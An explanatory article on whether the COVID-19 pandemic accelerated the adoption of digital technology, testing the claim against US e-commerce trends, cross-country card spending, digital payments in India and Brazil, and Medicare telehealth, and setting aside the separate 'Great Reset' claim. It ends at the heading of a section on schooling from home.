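# COVID-19, the Adoption of Digital Technology and AI, and the "Great Reset" Claim

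## The pandemic, the technologies and the two claims

COVID-19 is a respiratory disease that was first detected in Wuhan, China, at the end of 2019 and reached almost every country within months. To slow its spread, governments closed workplaces, schools and borders and told people to stay at home. Much of ordinary life moved online, including office meetings, school lessons, grocery shopping and doctor's visits.

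Two claims about that shift have circulated since 2020. The acceleration claim is that the pandemic packed years of digital change into a few months, as business executives said in surveys that year. The Great Reset claim is that an elite planned the change, or exploited the pandemic to push it through. Its name comes from an initiative published in June 2020 by the World Economic Forum (WEF), which runs the yearly Davos meeting of business and political leaders. Both claims are about adoption, and the Great Reset claim is also about power. Adoption here means the share of firms, workers or people that use a technology, or how much they use it.

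### The pandemic as an economic event

The World Health Organization (WHO) declared a global health emergency on 30 January 2020, when countries outside China had reported fewer than 100 cases and no deaths. It ended the emergency on 5 May 2023, and that day put reported deaths at almost seven million and the true toll at 20 million or more (WHO, 2023).

Governments imposed restrictions much more abruptly than they lifted them. *A year of living distantly* (Phillips, Zhang and Petherick, 2021) traced the restrictions with an Oxford database that scores the strictness of each country's rules from 0 to 100. At the start of March 2020, nine countries in ten scored 25 or less. By the end of the month, nine in ten scored between 45 and 95, although most had not yet recorded a COVID death. In April, almost 70% of countries had a compulsory stay-at-home order or curfew somewhere on their territory,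 a broad category that ranges from night curfews to militarised lockdowns.

Countries began easing restrictions in May, and their policies diverged from then on. The share of European countries with a stay-at-home order fell from over 60% in April to 5% by midsummer, but a dozen European governments imposed new orders in the last two weeks of October. From January to March 2021, about half the world's countries had an order in force at any given time. Business owners could not easily predict when the next one would come. The Philippines issued its first order at 19 new cases a day, its second at about 560 and its third at about 2,500, while Australia issued its first at 330 cases a day and a later one at 5.

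The pandemic stopped work on a larger scale than any recorded in earlier labour statistics. The ILO (2021), the United Nations' labour agency, estimated that the world lost 18.2% of its working hours in the second quarter of 2020, compared with the end of 2019. Over the whole year the loss was 8.8%, equal to 255 million full-time jobs and about four times the loss in the financial crisis of 2009. In April 2020, 41% of the world's workers lived in countries that had closed all but essential workplaces across the whole economy. By January 2021 fewer than 3% did, though 93% still lived in countries with some kind of workplace closure. Hotels, restaurants, shops and the arts lost huge numbers of jobs, while finance and information services added some, since their staff can do much of their work on a computer.

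Only about half of the lost hours came from people losing their jobs. The rest came from people who kept their jobs but worked fewer hours or none. Governments, especially in Europe, paid for this through job-retention schemes, which cover part of a worker's wage so that the employer keeps the worker on.

That was one part of a very large rescue. Lizarazo, Piazza and colleagues (2021), writing for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), counted $16.9 trillion in fiscal measures that governments had announced by October 2021, most of them due to expire that year. Firms and households received less cash than that total suggests. In January 2021, when the IMF's total was nearly $14 trillion, Rappler (2021) reported that $7.8 trillion was extra spending and forgone revenue and $6 trillion was guarantees, loans and equity injections. A guarantee costs the state nothing unless the borrower defaults.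 Rich countries could afford far more than poor ones. Lizarazo and colleagues estimated that government deficits rose from 3.0% of GDP in 2019 to 10.8% in 2020 in advanced economies, and from 3.9% to 5.2% in low-income developing countries.

Countries reopened at different times between 2021 and early 2023, depending on vaccines and on how much infection their governments would tolerate. China, the last large economy to reopen, dropped quarantine for incoming travellers on 8 January 2023, as reported in Semafor's *China to open up travel in January, ending last major zero-COVID curb*. This ended its zero-COVID strategy, which, according to Fortune (2023), had isolated the country for three years.

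The recession was deep and short. According to the World Bank's *Global recovery* (2026), global GDP per person fell by nearly 4% in 2020, the worst year since the Second World War, and it fell in close to 90% of economies. By 2025 it was about 10% above its 2019 level and only about 1% below its pre-pandemic path. But other shocks hit during the recovery. Supply chains broke down in 2021, energy prices surged after Russia invaded Ukraine in early 2022, and high inflation was followed by a steep rise in interest rates. The virus is therefore only one possible cause of a change in how firms used technology in 2022 or 2023.

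### The technologies

Digital technology is hardware and software that handles information in a form machines can read, such as the card reader on a café counter. The OECD (2024), an organisation of mostly rich countries that sets many statistical definitions, separates three terms that people often confuse. Digitisation converts paper and other analogue records into machine-readable data. Digitalisation uses digital technologies, data and connections to create new activities or change existing ones. Digital transformation refers to the economic and social effects of both. A clinic that scans its paper files has digitised them. If it then lets patients book and see test results online, it has digitalised part of its work. When many clinics do this, the resulting transformation includes fewer receptionists, patients who consult a doctor in another city, and some older people who can no longer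 get an appointment without help.

Automation is the use of machines or software to do tasks that people did before. A ticket gate that reads passes in place of an inspector is a simple example. A self-service checkout is a less clear case, because the machine takes over only part of the cashier's job and the customer does the scanning.

Artificial intelligence (AI) is harder to define. Under the OECD's revised definition, an AI system is a machine that infers from its input what to produce, whether a prediction, a recommendation, a decision or content such as text. An email spam filter qualifies because it predicts whether the account's owner would want to see a message, while a pocket calculator does not because it only applies fixed rules of arithmetic. The definition is wide enough to include machine learning, speech recognition and the software in some robots, so two surveys of firms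 about "AI" may measure different things.

Generative AI produces text, images or code on request. It came into wide use after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the OECD treats 2023 as the pivotal year for its spread. By then most countries had lifted their lockdowns, so the rapid adoption of generative AI cannot simply be counted as an effect of the pandemic.

A business can adopt one of these technologies without the others. A restaurant can join a delivery app, which is a digital technology, without automating its kitchen. A car plant can run welding robots that repeat one programmed movement, which is automation without AI. In 2025, according to Eurostat's *Digitalisation in Europe* (2026), 95% of businesses in the European Union had a broadband connection, 53% bought cloud services (storage or computing power rented over the internet), 24% had sold something online in the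 previous year and 20% used AI. The extent of use also varies widely within a category. Of the businesses that bought cloud services, 85% used them to host email, and a firm that used them for nothing else would still count as a cloud adopter.

Surveys elsewhere found the same uneven spread. *Digital technologies and performance incentives* (2024) uses a survey of Swiss workplaces from the pandemic period, in which around 60% used the cloud, about a quarter used AI or big-data tools and 8% used robots. In the United States, a survey of more than 300,000 firms found that only 3.2% used AI between 2016 and 2018, according to a column from CEPR, a network of economists. Zolas, Kroff and colleagues (2020), in *Advanced Technologies Adoption and Use by U.S. Firms*, found that technology adoption among American firms follows a hierarchy of increasing sophistication, with large firms in the lead.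 Digital records and cloud services are among the less sophisticated technologies, and AI is among the more sophisticated. Many firms adopt only the less sophisticated ones, so a jump in video calls or online orders is poor evidence of a jump in AI or robots.

### Why a crisis can speed adoption or slow it

In economic theory, a pandemic could either speed up or slow down the adoption of digital technology. Suppose a shop that has lost its walk-in customers is considering building a small warehouse for online orders. The warehouse costs €100,000 and would have no resale value. If customers keep buying online after the pandemic, it will bring in €180,000 over its life. If they return to shopping in person, it will bring in €40,000. The owner thinks the two outcomes are equally likely, so the average return is €110,000 and building now has an expected gain of €10,000.

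The owner may still do better by waiting a year to see which way customers have gone, then building only in the good case, for a gain of €80,000. That case has a 50% chance, so waiting is worth €40,000 on average, before subtracting whatever the shop loses by having no warehouse in the meantime. More uncertainty makes waiting more attractive. If the possible returns were €220,000 and nothing, the average return would still be €110,000, but the value of waiting would rise to €60,000. A pandemic of unknown length increases uncertainty in this way, and it most discourages investments that the owner cannot undo. Lost revenue also discourages investment, since an owner without cash or credit cannot build even if they want to.

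The pandemic may speed up adoption by making delay more expensive. A shop without online ordering loses a few sales in an ordinary year, but in a lockdown it may lose nearly all of them. In the first version of the example, the owner does better to build at once when a year's delay would lose more than €30,000. Lockdowns also make it easier to reorganise a workplace, because one that is already shut has little production to interrupt.

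Before the pandemic, many people had never tried a video consultation or a week of working from home, so they did not know whether it suited them. Trying takes effort, and some of these technologies, such as video calls, are useless until others have them too. Lockdowns also served as a forced experiment, making millions of people try at the same time. Some would have found the new way better than they had assumed and kept it, while others would have gone back as soon as they could. This is a reason to expect some lasting change, but it does not show how much.

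Government support can also either help or hinder the adoption of technology. Money that keeps a firm in business preserves its investment plans, but a scheme that pays the wages of idle staff gives the firm less reason to replace them with machines.

Both forces can act on the same firm. The shop owner who postpones the warehouse can sign up to a delivery platform the same afternoon and cancel next month. So one would expect firms in a crisis to favour cheap tools they can later drop rather than expensive equipment they cannot, and business surveys fit this fairly well. An article from Brookings, a research institute in Washington, reports that among firms researchers followed through the pandemic, more than 60% on average changed nothing about how they did business between April and August 2020. By the end of January 2021, close to 60% had expanded their use of digital technology, invested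 in it or introduced a new product. A second Brookings article, on firms in several EU countries, reports that the share that had started or increased their use of digital platforms rose from 21% in May 2020 to 46% by July 2022. It describes most of this as "low-hanging fruits" as opposed to investment in new technologies.

These numbers need some care because a running count of firms that have made a change since the pandemic began is almost bound to rise, and some of those firms would have made the change anyway. The average also hides differences between firms. Avalos, Cirera and colleagues (2024), in *Firms' digitalization during the COVID-19 pandemic*, followed firms in 57 mostly developing countries and found that digital use rose while the gap between more and less digital firms widened.

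### Why the two claims are separate

The acceleration claim and the Great Reset claim could each be true without the other. People often argue for them together, but evidence for one is mostly not evidence for the other. If online grocery orders trebled in the spring of 2020, closed restaurants and fear of infection would be enough to explain it, and the increase would not show whether anyone had wanted it beforehand. Likewise, an organisation can publish a detailed plan for remaking the world economy, and governments can still do something else.

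The two claims also need different evidence. Testing the acceleration claim means measuring adoption and comparing it with an estimate of what adoption would have been without the pandemic. For the Great Reset claim, one has to find out who decided what, when and why, and whether those decisions caused the changes that people attribute to them. Adoption data are relevant to the Great Reset claim too, because if the use of a technology never rose above its earlier path, nobody succeeded in using the pandemic to increase it. A rise leaves open whether anyone planned it, even where it is obvious who profited, since a maker of video-call software gains from a lockdown whether or not it had any part in ordering one.

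## What counts as acceleration, tested on online shopping

People who say the pandemic "accelerated" online shopping can mean several different effects, some of which would have vanished by now. Suppose online shops took 10% of a country's retail sales in 2019, and their share had been growing by one percentage point a year. At that pace, the share would reach 17% in 2026. This path is the counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without the pandemic. The table compares three possible effects of the pandemic with it.

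| Online share of retail sales | 2019 | 2020 | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 10% | 11% | 13% | 17% |
| Temporary spike | 10% | 15% | 13% | 17% |
| Level shift | 10% | 14% | 16% | 20% |
| Faster growth | 10% | 11.5% | 14.5% | 20.5% |

A temporary spike is a rise above the counterfactual that later disappears. In the example, lockdowns push the share four points above that level in 2020, and the gap is gone two years later.

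A level shift is a lasting jump. The share gains three extra points in 2020, then grows at its old pace, so it is still three points above the counterfactual in 2026. If growth instead stops after the jump, for instance because everyone who could use the technology already does, the lead lasts only until the counterfactual catches up. A share that jumped to 14% and stayed there would lose its lead in 2023, when the counterfactual also reaches 14%. The jump would then count as a temporary spike, even though the share never fell.

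Faster growth is a lasting increase in the rate at which adoption rises, and it is the only one of these patterns that is strictly acceleration. Here the share gains 1.5 points a year instead of one. The lead is only half a point in 2020, but it reaches 3.5 points by 2026 and keeps widening. From the 2026 figures alone, it is hard to tell faster growth (20.5%) from a level shift (20%). Separating the two takes several years of data after the shock.

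In the fourth pattern, redirection, people or firms change which technologies they adopt without adopting more in total. For example, a retailer might plan to spend $8 million on warehouse machinery and $2 million on its website, then spend $5 million on each when the pandemic comes. An analyst who looked only at websites would see spending at more than double the planned amount and report a boom, although the retailer's total technology spending would still be the planned $10 million.

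### Five years ahead, for one quarter

To tell these patterns apart in real data, one can draw a straight line through the years before 2020, extend it, and subtract it from what happened:

deviation = actual share − (*a* + *b* × *t*)

years gained = deviation ÷ (4 × *b*)

Here *t* is the number of quarters since the line starts, *a* is the share at the start and *b* is the rise per quarter, so 4 × *b* is a year's normal growth. The second formula converts a gap in percentage points into how far ahead of schedule a technology is, the measure executives like to use.

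The United States has unusually good data for this, with quarterly figures going back to 1999. The Census Bureau estimates the online share of retail sales from a sample of about 10,800 retail firms. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Quarterly Retail E-Commerce Sales* (2026) counts a sale as online if the buyer placed the order or agreed the price and terms over the internet or a similar network, even if the buyer paid in person. The Bureau does not class restaurants, travel sites and ticket agencies as retail, so takeaway deliveries and flight bookings do not count. The figures below are seasonally adjusted unless marked otherwise, which removes the Christmas peak.

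The U.S. Census Bureau's *E-Commerce Retail Sales as a Percent of Total Sales* (2026, May version) shows that e-commerce rose from 6.9% of retail sales in the first quarter of 2015 to 11.2% in the last quarter of 2019, or about 0.226 points a quarter and 0.9 a year. At that rate, the share would have reached about 11.7% by the second quarter of 2020. It actually reached 16.3%, roughly 4.6 points higher, which equals about five years of growth at the earlier rate.

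The people who said in 2020 that online shopping had jumped years ahead were right about that spring. But the lead shrank almost at once, to about three years by the last quarter of 2020 and less than one year by the second quarter of 2022, when the online share was 14.2% and the trend line was at 13.5%. The share first reached 16.3% in the second quarter of 2020 and did not return to that level until the second quarter of 2025. In the first quarter of 2026, the share and the trend line were both at 16.9%.

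The U.S. Census Bureau's *E-Commerce Retail Sales* (2026) shows that online sales rose from $205 billion in the second quarter of 2020 to $242 billion two years later, even as their share of retail sales fell by two percentage points. The share fell because sales in physical shops grew faster as people returned to them. These figures are not adjusted for inflation, so some of the growth reflects higher prices. Between early 2015 and late 2019, online sales grew by about 14% a year. At that rate, they would have reached about $363 billion in the third quarter of 2026. They reached $347 billion, even though several years of high inflation had raised the total.

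The share also did not grow faster after the disruption ended. In the May figures, it gained about 0.7 percentage points a year from its low in the second quarter of 2022 to the first quarter of 2026, compared with 0.9 before the pandemic. The level shift had also disappeared in these figures.

### What the 2026 revision changed

The figures matched at 16.9% for only a few months. By August the U.S. Census Bureau had raised the first-quarter figure to 17.0%. On 28 September, according to its *Monthly Retail Trade*, it revised its monthly retail estimates using historical corrections and the results of its annual surveys for 2023 and 2024.

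In November, the U.S. Census Bureau raised its estimate of the online share of retail sales for the first quarter of 2026 from 16.8% to 17.3%, before seasonal adjustment. The change was larger than usual and, unexpectedly, came from a cut of about 3% in the Bureau's estimate of total retail sales, while its estimate of online sales hardly moved from $302 billion. Applying the same cut to the seasonally adjusted total gives an adjusted share of about 17.7%.

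PYMNTS's *eCommerce Captures Nearly a Third of US Retail Sales Growth* (2026) reports that online shops took nearly 18% of retail sales in the third quarter, based on results released on 19 November 2026. The trend line from 2015 reaches 17.3% in that quarter, so the deviation is a little over half a percentage point, or roughly six to eight months of normal growth. The older figures had put it at zero. The new figures also slightly raise growth since the 2022 low, to about 0.9 points a year, which matches the old pace.

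This calculation assumes that the revision left the shares for 2015 to 2019 mostly unchanged. That is likely, since the new survey results cover 2023 and 2024, but the historical corrections may reach further back. Half a point is also about the size of the sampling error. The Bureau gives the share a standard error of 0.3 points, so the 90% margin is about half a point either way. The figure for the peak has changed slightly, from 16.1% in the U.S. Census Bureau's *Share of Online Retail Sales Soaring* to 16.3% later. None of this supports a five-year lead, but these data can't show whether the pandemic left American online shopping exactly on its old path or a few months ahead of it.

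Online shops have only 18% of the retail market but accounted for almost a third of the growth in retail sales over the year. Their sales rose 10.4%, against 5.6% for retail as a whole. The headline of the PYMNTS article could mislead readers into seeing this as a takeover. Whenever online shops' share of a growing market rises, they account for more of the growth than of total sales, and their share has been rising since the Bureau began to count.

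### Which trend to compare with

The choice of trend line adds more uncertainty than the revision does. Nobody can observe how online shopping would have grown from 2020 to 2026 without a pandemic, and several reasonable ways of estimating it from past data give different results.

| How the old trend continues | First quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line between the end points, 1999 to 2019 | 14.5% | 14.8% |
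| Straight line fitted to every quarter, 2015 to 2019 | 16.3% | 16.7% |
| Straight line between the end points, 2015 to 2019 | 16.9% | 17.3% |
| Straight line between the end points, 2017 to 2019 | 17.6% | 18.1% |
| S-curve with a ceiling of 30%, from 2015 | 17.9% | 18.4% |
| Constant percentage growth, from 2015 | 21.2% | 22.3% |
| Actual share | 16.9% in May, about 17.7% revised | nearly 18% |

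The two most extreme baselines give opposite results from the same official data. If the baseline is a straight line from 1999, the pandemic raised the level of online shopping by about three points, or roughly six years of growth at that line's slow pace. If the baseline is constant percentage growth, online shopping in 2026 is more than four points below trend, which would mean the pandemic set it back.

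The long line is too low because growth had sped up well before COVID-19. The share gained about half a point a year on average over the two decades to 2019, but 0.9 a year in the last five. A slow yardstick inflates the result twice, since it makes the gap larger and then divides it by a smaller number. ITIF's *E-Commerce Leapt From 10.5 Percent of Retail Sales to 14.6 Percent* (2022), from a technology-policy think tank in Washington, is a good case to try this on. It compares the jump of 4.1 points in 2020 with average growth of 0.49 points a year since 1998. Measured that way, the year 2020 brought over seven years' gain. At the pace of 2015 to 2019 the same jump comes to about three and a half. (ITIF itself thought that the growth rate of 2020 was probably a temporary shock.)

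Constant percentage growth fails for a different reason. From 2015 to 2019 the share grew by about 10.7% of its own value each year. Growth at that constant rate adds more percentage points every year, and it would have Americans buying everything online by 2041, after which the share would exceed 100%, which is impossible. A straight line would also pass 100%, but only after about a century, so the limit doesn't matter over six years.

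The growth before 2020 may have been the early part of an S-curve rather than an exponential curve that would run until 2041. New technologies often spread along an S-curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as they near a ceiling, and the early part looks very much like constant percentage growth. The projection then depends on the ceiling. An S-curve through the same two end points reaches about 20% in early 2026 if all retail could eventually move online, 18.8% if online shopping tops out at 40%, and 17.9% if it tops out at 30%. A ceiling of 100% is implausible because people will still buy some things in person, such as petrol or milk they forgot to order, but the data from before 2020 cannot show where the true ceiling is.

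It is also unclear from the pre-pandemic figures whether growth was still speeding up. In the four years to the last quarter of 2019, the online share rose by 0.8, 0.9, 0.8 and then 1.3 percentage points. Without the final year, the trend is close to a straight line. If the larger gain in that year is given weight, online shopping was already accelerating before the pandemic. That gain also explains why the line from 2017 is steeper than the one from 2015, and why a line fitted to all twenty quarters, which gives the final year less influence, is less steep than both.

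If the share would have reached 22% by late 2026 without the pandemic, then being forced to shop online left people doing much less of it than they would have done anyway. It is hard to think of a big enough reason for that. The straight lines from 2015 and 2017 and the S-curve with a moderate ceiling don't require such an explanation. They put the actual share between half a point below its old path and a little over a point above it. On these figures, a small level shift is possible, but a lasting jump of five years is not.

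### Card spending in 47 economies

The United States could be unusual because it has huge online retailers and had short, patchy lockdowns. *Back to Trend* (Alcedo, Cavallo and colleagues, 2022, revised October 2023) offers the broadest check on this. It uses every transaction cleared through the Mastercard network between January 2018 and April 2023 in 47 economies where the company handles more than a fifth of the card market.

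Their measure differs from the Census Bureau's. It counts a payment as online whenever the card was not present at the point of sale, which includes telephone and mail orders, and it also covers restaurants, hotels and airlines. For each economy, they calculated the online share of all card spending, fitted a straight line to the monthly figures for 2018 and 2019, and extended it forward.

On average across the 47 economies, the online share of spending peaked 57% above its 2019 level, as in a rise from 10% to 15.7%. By April 2023 it was still 16% above 2019, but pre-pandemic trends alone would have raised it by about 15%. The pandemic could therefore explain only about one percentage point of that 16% rise.

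The results change slightly when Alcedo and colleagues weight each economy by its Mastercard spending, which gives bigger markets more influence. With this weighting, the online share was 3.1 percentage points above trend at the peak and 0.6 points above it in April 2023, so about a fifth of the original deviation remained a little over three years after the first lockdowns. It might have shrunk further since, as it did in the American retail figures after 2023.

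Two years is a short base for a trend projected over more than three years. In the American data, moving the start of the line from 2015 to 2017 shifted the forecast by 0.7 points, as much as the entire deviation remaining in the Mastercard study. A different base period could therefore create or remove that last fifth. The finding of a large fall from the peak is much more secure. Alcedo and colleagues also compared their results with official retail statistics for two countries. The American figures had returned to trend there too, while Britain's remained slightly above it.

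In about 30% of the economies, the online share was still above its trend in April 2023. Most were only slightly above, but Bahrain, Croatia and Slovenia were well above. Among types of business, chemists, clothing shops, sellers of electrical appliances and car rental firms kept a larger online share than their trends implied, while hotels, recreation and mail order had fallen clearly below theirs. Part of the lasting change looks like a shift in online spending between types of business, since some gained and others lost while the overall share was close to its old trend.

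The online share of card payments swung most at restaurants and bars. It rose from 7.3% in 2019 to 32.6% at the peak, when restaurants in many places could legally serve meals only by delivery. By April 2023 it was below its trend.

#### Why the surge faded

To find what drove the surge, Alcedo and colleagues compared monthly changes in each economy's deviation from trend with changes in other conditions. The clearest factor was how much time people spent at home, which Google estimates from phone locations. A one-point rise in that index went with a rise of about 0.4 points in the online share relative to trend. More generous government support went with more online spending mostly where restrictions were strict, presumably because households had money and few other places to spend it. These are correlations between countries that differed in many other ways, but the surge did end as the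 restrictions and payments ended, which is consistent with their having contributed to it.

Lockdown could have had a lasting effect by forcing people and firms to learn to trade online. To test for this, Alcedo and colleagues measured the share of active firms that had ever sold online and the share of active consumers that had ever bought online. The more surprising result is that both kept rising even while the online share of spending fell back. People had evidently learned to shop online but still returned to physical shops.

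That count has a weakness, since a measure of who has *ever* done something rarely goes down. It also reveals little about how many of the new online shoppers enjoyed it. But it does make it less likely that people had stayed with physical shops because they did not know how to shop online. When Alcedo and colleagues added the two measures to their statistical model, firms' ability to sell online seemed to go with a larger online share, but the link did not hold up when they varied the model. Online shopping differs in this respect from remote work, where much of the change lasted after the forced trial.

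#### How the verdict changed with more data

A year and a half earlier, the same researchers had reached a somewhat different conclusion in *Pandemic's E-commerce Surge Proves Less Persistent, More Varied* (Alcedo, Cavallo and colleagues, 2022), a summary for the IMF with data through September 2021. The online share of spending had risen from 10.3% in 2019 to 14.9% at the peak, then fallen to 12.2% in 2021, and most of the deviation from trend had already disappeared. But they saw a more persistent shift in restaurants, health care and parts of retail, such as department stores, electronics and clothing. They also listed Brazil among the countries where the online share had stayed above trend.

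With another 19 months of data, restaurants and retail as a broad category had fallen below their trends, although clothing and electrical appliances kept some of their gains. Brazil's retail share had also fallen below its trend. The earlier reading was reasonable at the time. In September 2021, as the researchers pointed out, many diners were still avoiding restaurants, so the high share of delivered meals could equally have reflected a new habit or the effect of pandemic restrictions. The data could not yet distinguish a lasting shift from a spike that was fading slowly.

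### Companies that bet on a permanent jump

Companies had to decide much sooner than researchers did. Shopify, a Canadian firm that supplies the software behind many online shops, faced the shop owner's choice between building and waiting on a much larger scale, and it expanded. In July 2022 its chief executive, Tobi Lütke, told employees in a memo that the company would lay off about 10% of its staff. He took the blame, writing "I got this wrong", and explained that Shopify had bet that the online share of retail would "permanently leap ahead by 5 or even 10 years", but the share was now heading back to roughly where pre-COVID data would have put it.

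This was a bet on a level shift, in the sense used above. In the second quarter of 2020, the American share was five years ahead, the lower figure in the bet. By the middle of 2022, it would have had to reach about 18% to still be five years ahead and more than 22% to be ten years ahead, but it was 14.2%.

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, made a similar mistake. It earns its money from advertising, much of it for things sold online, so its revenue had risen sharply with online orders. Its workforce grew from about 45,000 at the end of 2019 to about 87,000 in September 2022. Two months later its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, cut more than 11,000 jobs, about 13% of the workforce. He wrote to staff that many people, himself included, had predicted "a permanent acceleration" that would outlast the pandemic, but that online commerce had returned to its earlier trend. He also blamed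 the weak economy, stronger competition and the loss of data for targeting advertisements, so the job cuts can't be attributed to the misjudged trend alone.

By the end of 2021 there was already evidence against the bet, although online sales had not fallen dramatically. After a sharp initial drop from 16.3%, the American online share had stayed between 14.5% and 15.0% since the summer of 2020, which could pass for a new and higher plateau. But if the level had shifted and growth had continued at the old pace, the share would have risen from 15.0% at the end of 2020 to 15.9% a year later. Instead it slipped to 14.6%, and its lead over the old trend almost halved, from three years to less than two.

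## Payments, medical visits and schooling online

Online shopping surged in 2020 and then mostly returned to its earlier trend. Shop payments, doctor's visits and school lessons moved online in the same months, but the share that stayed online differed widely among them.

| | Before 2020 | Peak | Latest figure | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults in developing countries outside China who pay merchants digitally | No survey figure | None so far | 24% in 2024 | Continued growth, perhaps with a level shift |
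| Patients in traditional US Medicare who have a visit by phone or video | Under 3% | 48% in 2020 | 23% in 2025 | Temporary spike on top of a level shift |
| Pupils who take their lessons remotely | Very few | Most pupils with access, spring 2020 | Very few | Temporary spike |

### First-time digital payments

The widest evidence on payments in poorer countries comes from the Global Findex, a World Bank survey of how adults save, borrow and pay. The 2021 round was the first to cover digital payments to merchants, made by card, phone or internet, in a shop or online. According to the World Bank's *Global Findex Database 2021 survey headline findings*, 20% of adults in developing economies outside China had made such a payment, and about 40% of those had first done so after the pandemic began. That 20% is 720 million people, according to a World Bank blog post, so roughly 290 million were new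 users, including more than 80 million in India. China had over 100 million more new users.

That is close to 400 million people. Some of them would have started anyway, but nobody can say how many because no earlier round included a question about merchants.

*The Global Findex Database 2025* (Klapper, Singer and colleagues, 2025) also covers a broader question with a longer record, whether adults made or received any digital payment. In low- and middle-income economies, the share who had done so rose from 34% in 2014 to 62% in 2024. It rose by about 22 percentage points in the seven years to 2021 and six in the next three, so growth slowed from roughly three points a year to two. This is evidence against faster growth in the strict sense. The slowdown is consistent with a level shift that brought some people in early, but also with a technology running out of new users, since about 80%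 of people with an account already made or received digital payments in 2021.

Unlike online shopping, merchant payments did not fall back. The share of adults making them rose from 35% in 2021 to 42% in 2024. Without China, where the share is 80%, the average rose from 20% to 24%. The share grew from 24% to 51% in Vietnam and from 37% to 56% in Kenya.

Part of the remaining rise came from Iran, where the share went up by 64 points in three years. Because Iran has about 90 million people, that increase adds roughly one point to the average outside China. The survey method may explain some of the jump, since interviewers in 2024 reached Iranians by phone with a shortened questionnaire. In the rest of the Middle East and North Africa, only 7% of adults had paid a merchant digitally.

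### Payment systems that were already on the way

India and Brazil show how much of the growth in digital payments had other causes. Both have a state-backed system that moves money between ordinary accounts within seconds, at any hour. (Neither is a central bank digital currency, which would be a new form of money.)

India's Unified Payments Interface (UPI) dates from 2016. A customer typically scans a QR code on the shop counter and approves the payment on a phone. The table shows the number of UPI payments, with figures from the Government of India's *Economic Survey 2021-22 Statistical Appendix* and the National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), which runs UPI.

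| Year to March | UPI payments (billions) | Growth on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0.9 | |
| 2019 | 5.4 | 485% |
| 2020 | 12.5 | 134% |
| 2021 | 22.3 | 78% |
| 2022 | about 45 | about 100% |
| 2023 | 83.8 | about 85% |
| 2024 | 131.2 | 57% |
| 2025 | 185.9 | 42% |

UPI payments had more than doubled in the year before India's first national lockdown, which began in the last week of March 2020. Growth was slower in the first pandemic year, partly because Indians were buying less of everything, so UPI's share of all digital transactions is a fairer measure for that year. That share rose from 17% to more than 27% in the year to March 2020, then to 40% in the following year, according to India's Press Information Bureau. The gain was about 10 percentage points before the pandemic and about 13 during its first year, so the pandemic may have added a little. Many of India's 80 million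 newcomers would probably have started within a year or two anyway.

UPI grew by about 90% a year for three years after March 2020, although percentage growth usually falls quickly as a new technology gets bigger. The pandemic may have given it a lasting push, but the sustained growth could just as well be the middle of an ordinary S-curve. According to Business Today's *A Decade in Numbers*, Indians were making 23.7 billion UPI payments a month by July 2026, more than in the whole of the first pandemic year.

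The number of payments exaggerates the growth of UPI, because people now use it for smaller purchases. The average UPI payment fell from 1,848 rupees in 2021 to 1,313 in 2025, according to the Reserve Bank of India's *Payment System Report, December 2025* (2026). Over those years, the number of UPI payments grew almost sixfold and their value about fourfold. Payments by other digital methods also grew, from about 25 billion to 39 billion, so UPI's growth was not a shift away from those methods.

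Brazil's central bank planned Pix, its instant payment system, before the pandemic, although the system launched during it. According to the World Bank's *Case Study* (2022), in May 2018 the bank opened the discussions that led to Pix because Brazilians still paid mostly in cash, although banks offered plenty of digital alternatives. Crowdfund Insider's *Central Bank of Brazil to Introduce Instant Payments Platform PIX* reports that on 19 February 2020 the bank announced a launch in November. Brazil confirmed its first COVID case a week later, and Pix launched in November as planned.

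In little over a year, 67% of Brazilian adults had signed up for Pix, the central bank's payment system. *Central banks, the monetary system and public payment infrastructures* (2022), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, attributes this to the central bank's decisions to both build the system and write its rules, and to make large banks join, so that new users could immediately pay almost anyone. Payments between individuals were also free. By 2025, about 86% of adults used Pix, according to figures the central bank's president presented in August (Galipolo, 2026). Fear of infection may have contributed to the early sign-ups, but there is no pre-pandemic Pix data to compare them with.

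### Medical visits by phone and video

Telehealth in the United States is a much clearer case of a lasting jump. The best long series covers traditional Medicare, the part of the government's health insurance for older and disabled people that pays doctors directly. The *Medicare Telehealth Trends Report* (2026) from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, covers patients who received a service that Medicare would pay for by video or phone. The share who had at least one video or phone visit was 48% in 2020, 34% in 2021, 29% in 2022, 25% in both 2023 and 2024, and 23%, or 6.4 million people, in 2025.

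The agency's series starts in January 2020, but telehealth use was very low before then. The US health department counted about 840,000 telehealth visits in traditional Medicare in 2019. Even if each visit had been by a different patient, those patients would equal less than 3% of the 31 million patients in the 2020 count. Telehealth use has fallen by about half from its peak but is still many times its 2019 level.

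*What to Know About Medicare Coverage of Telehealth* (2026), from the health-policy research organisation KFF, reports a smaller increase. It found that 12.5% of patients used telehealth in the second quarter of 2025, nearly twice its pre-pandemic baseline of 6.9%. (Quarterly shares are lower than yearly ones because a patient with one video visit a year counts in only one quarter.) But the baseline is from the first quarter of 2020, which includes the first weeks of lockdown, so the true increase must be larger.

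Payment rules had kept telehealth rare. Before March 2020, Medicare generally paid for it only if the patient lived in a rural area, travelled to an approved site such as a clinic, and spoke by video to a doctor who had treated them within the past three years. That month, the health secretary waived most of these limits. Telehealth use therefore jumped in the spring of 2020 both because patients suddenly needed to avoid waiting rooms and because the law had restricted it until then. The trend from before 2020 is a poor counterfactual because it reflects those restrictions as well as patient demand.

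The waivers were due to end with the public health emergency, which ran until May 2023, but Congress has repeatedly renewed them through short extensions, which Brown University's *Medicare Telehealth Flexibilities at Risk of Expiration* traces back to December 2022. Many of the waivers lapsed on 1 October 2025, when the government shut down, and Congress restored them retroactively on 12 November. They now run until the end of 2027. DecisionHealth's *Telehealth claims continue to fall, as eligibility wavers* tentatively links the 2025 dip in telehealth use to the shutdown and the uncertainty around it. This is plausible, though use had been declining gradually for years.

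Lawmakers hesitate partly because of the cost. Easy access to telehealth may add visits as well as replace in-person ones, and KFF cites research that found modest increases in visits and spending where telehealth was common. Fraud seems to be a smaller problem. Government investigators judged that 0.2% of the providers who billed for telehealth in the first year of the pandemic had billing patterns that posed a high risk to Medicare.

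Mental health care is the main exception to these repeated renewals. In a 2021 law, Congress permanently allowed Medicare patients to receive it remotely at home, in cities as well as rural areas.

### Schooling from home

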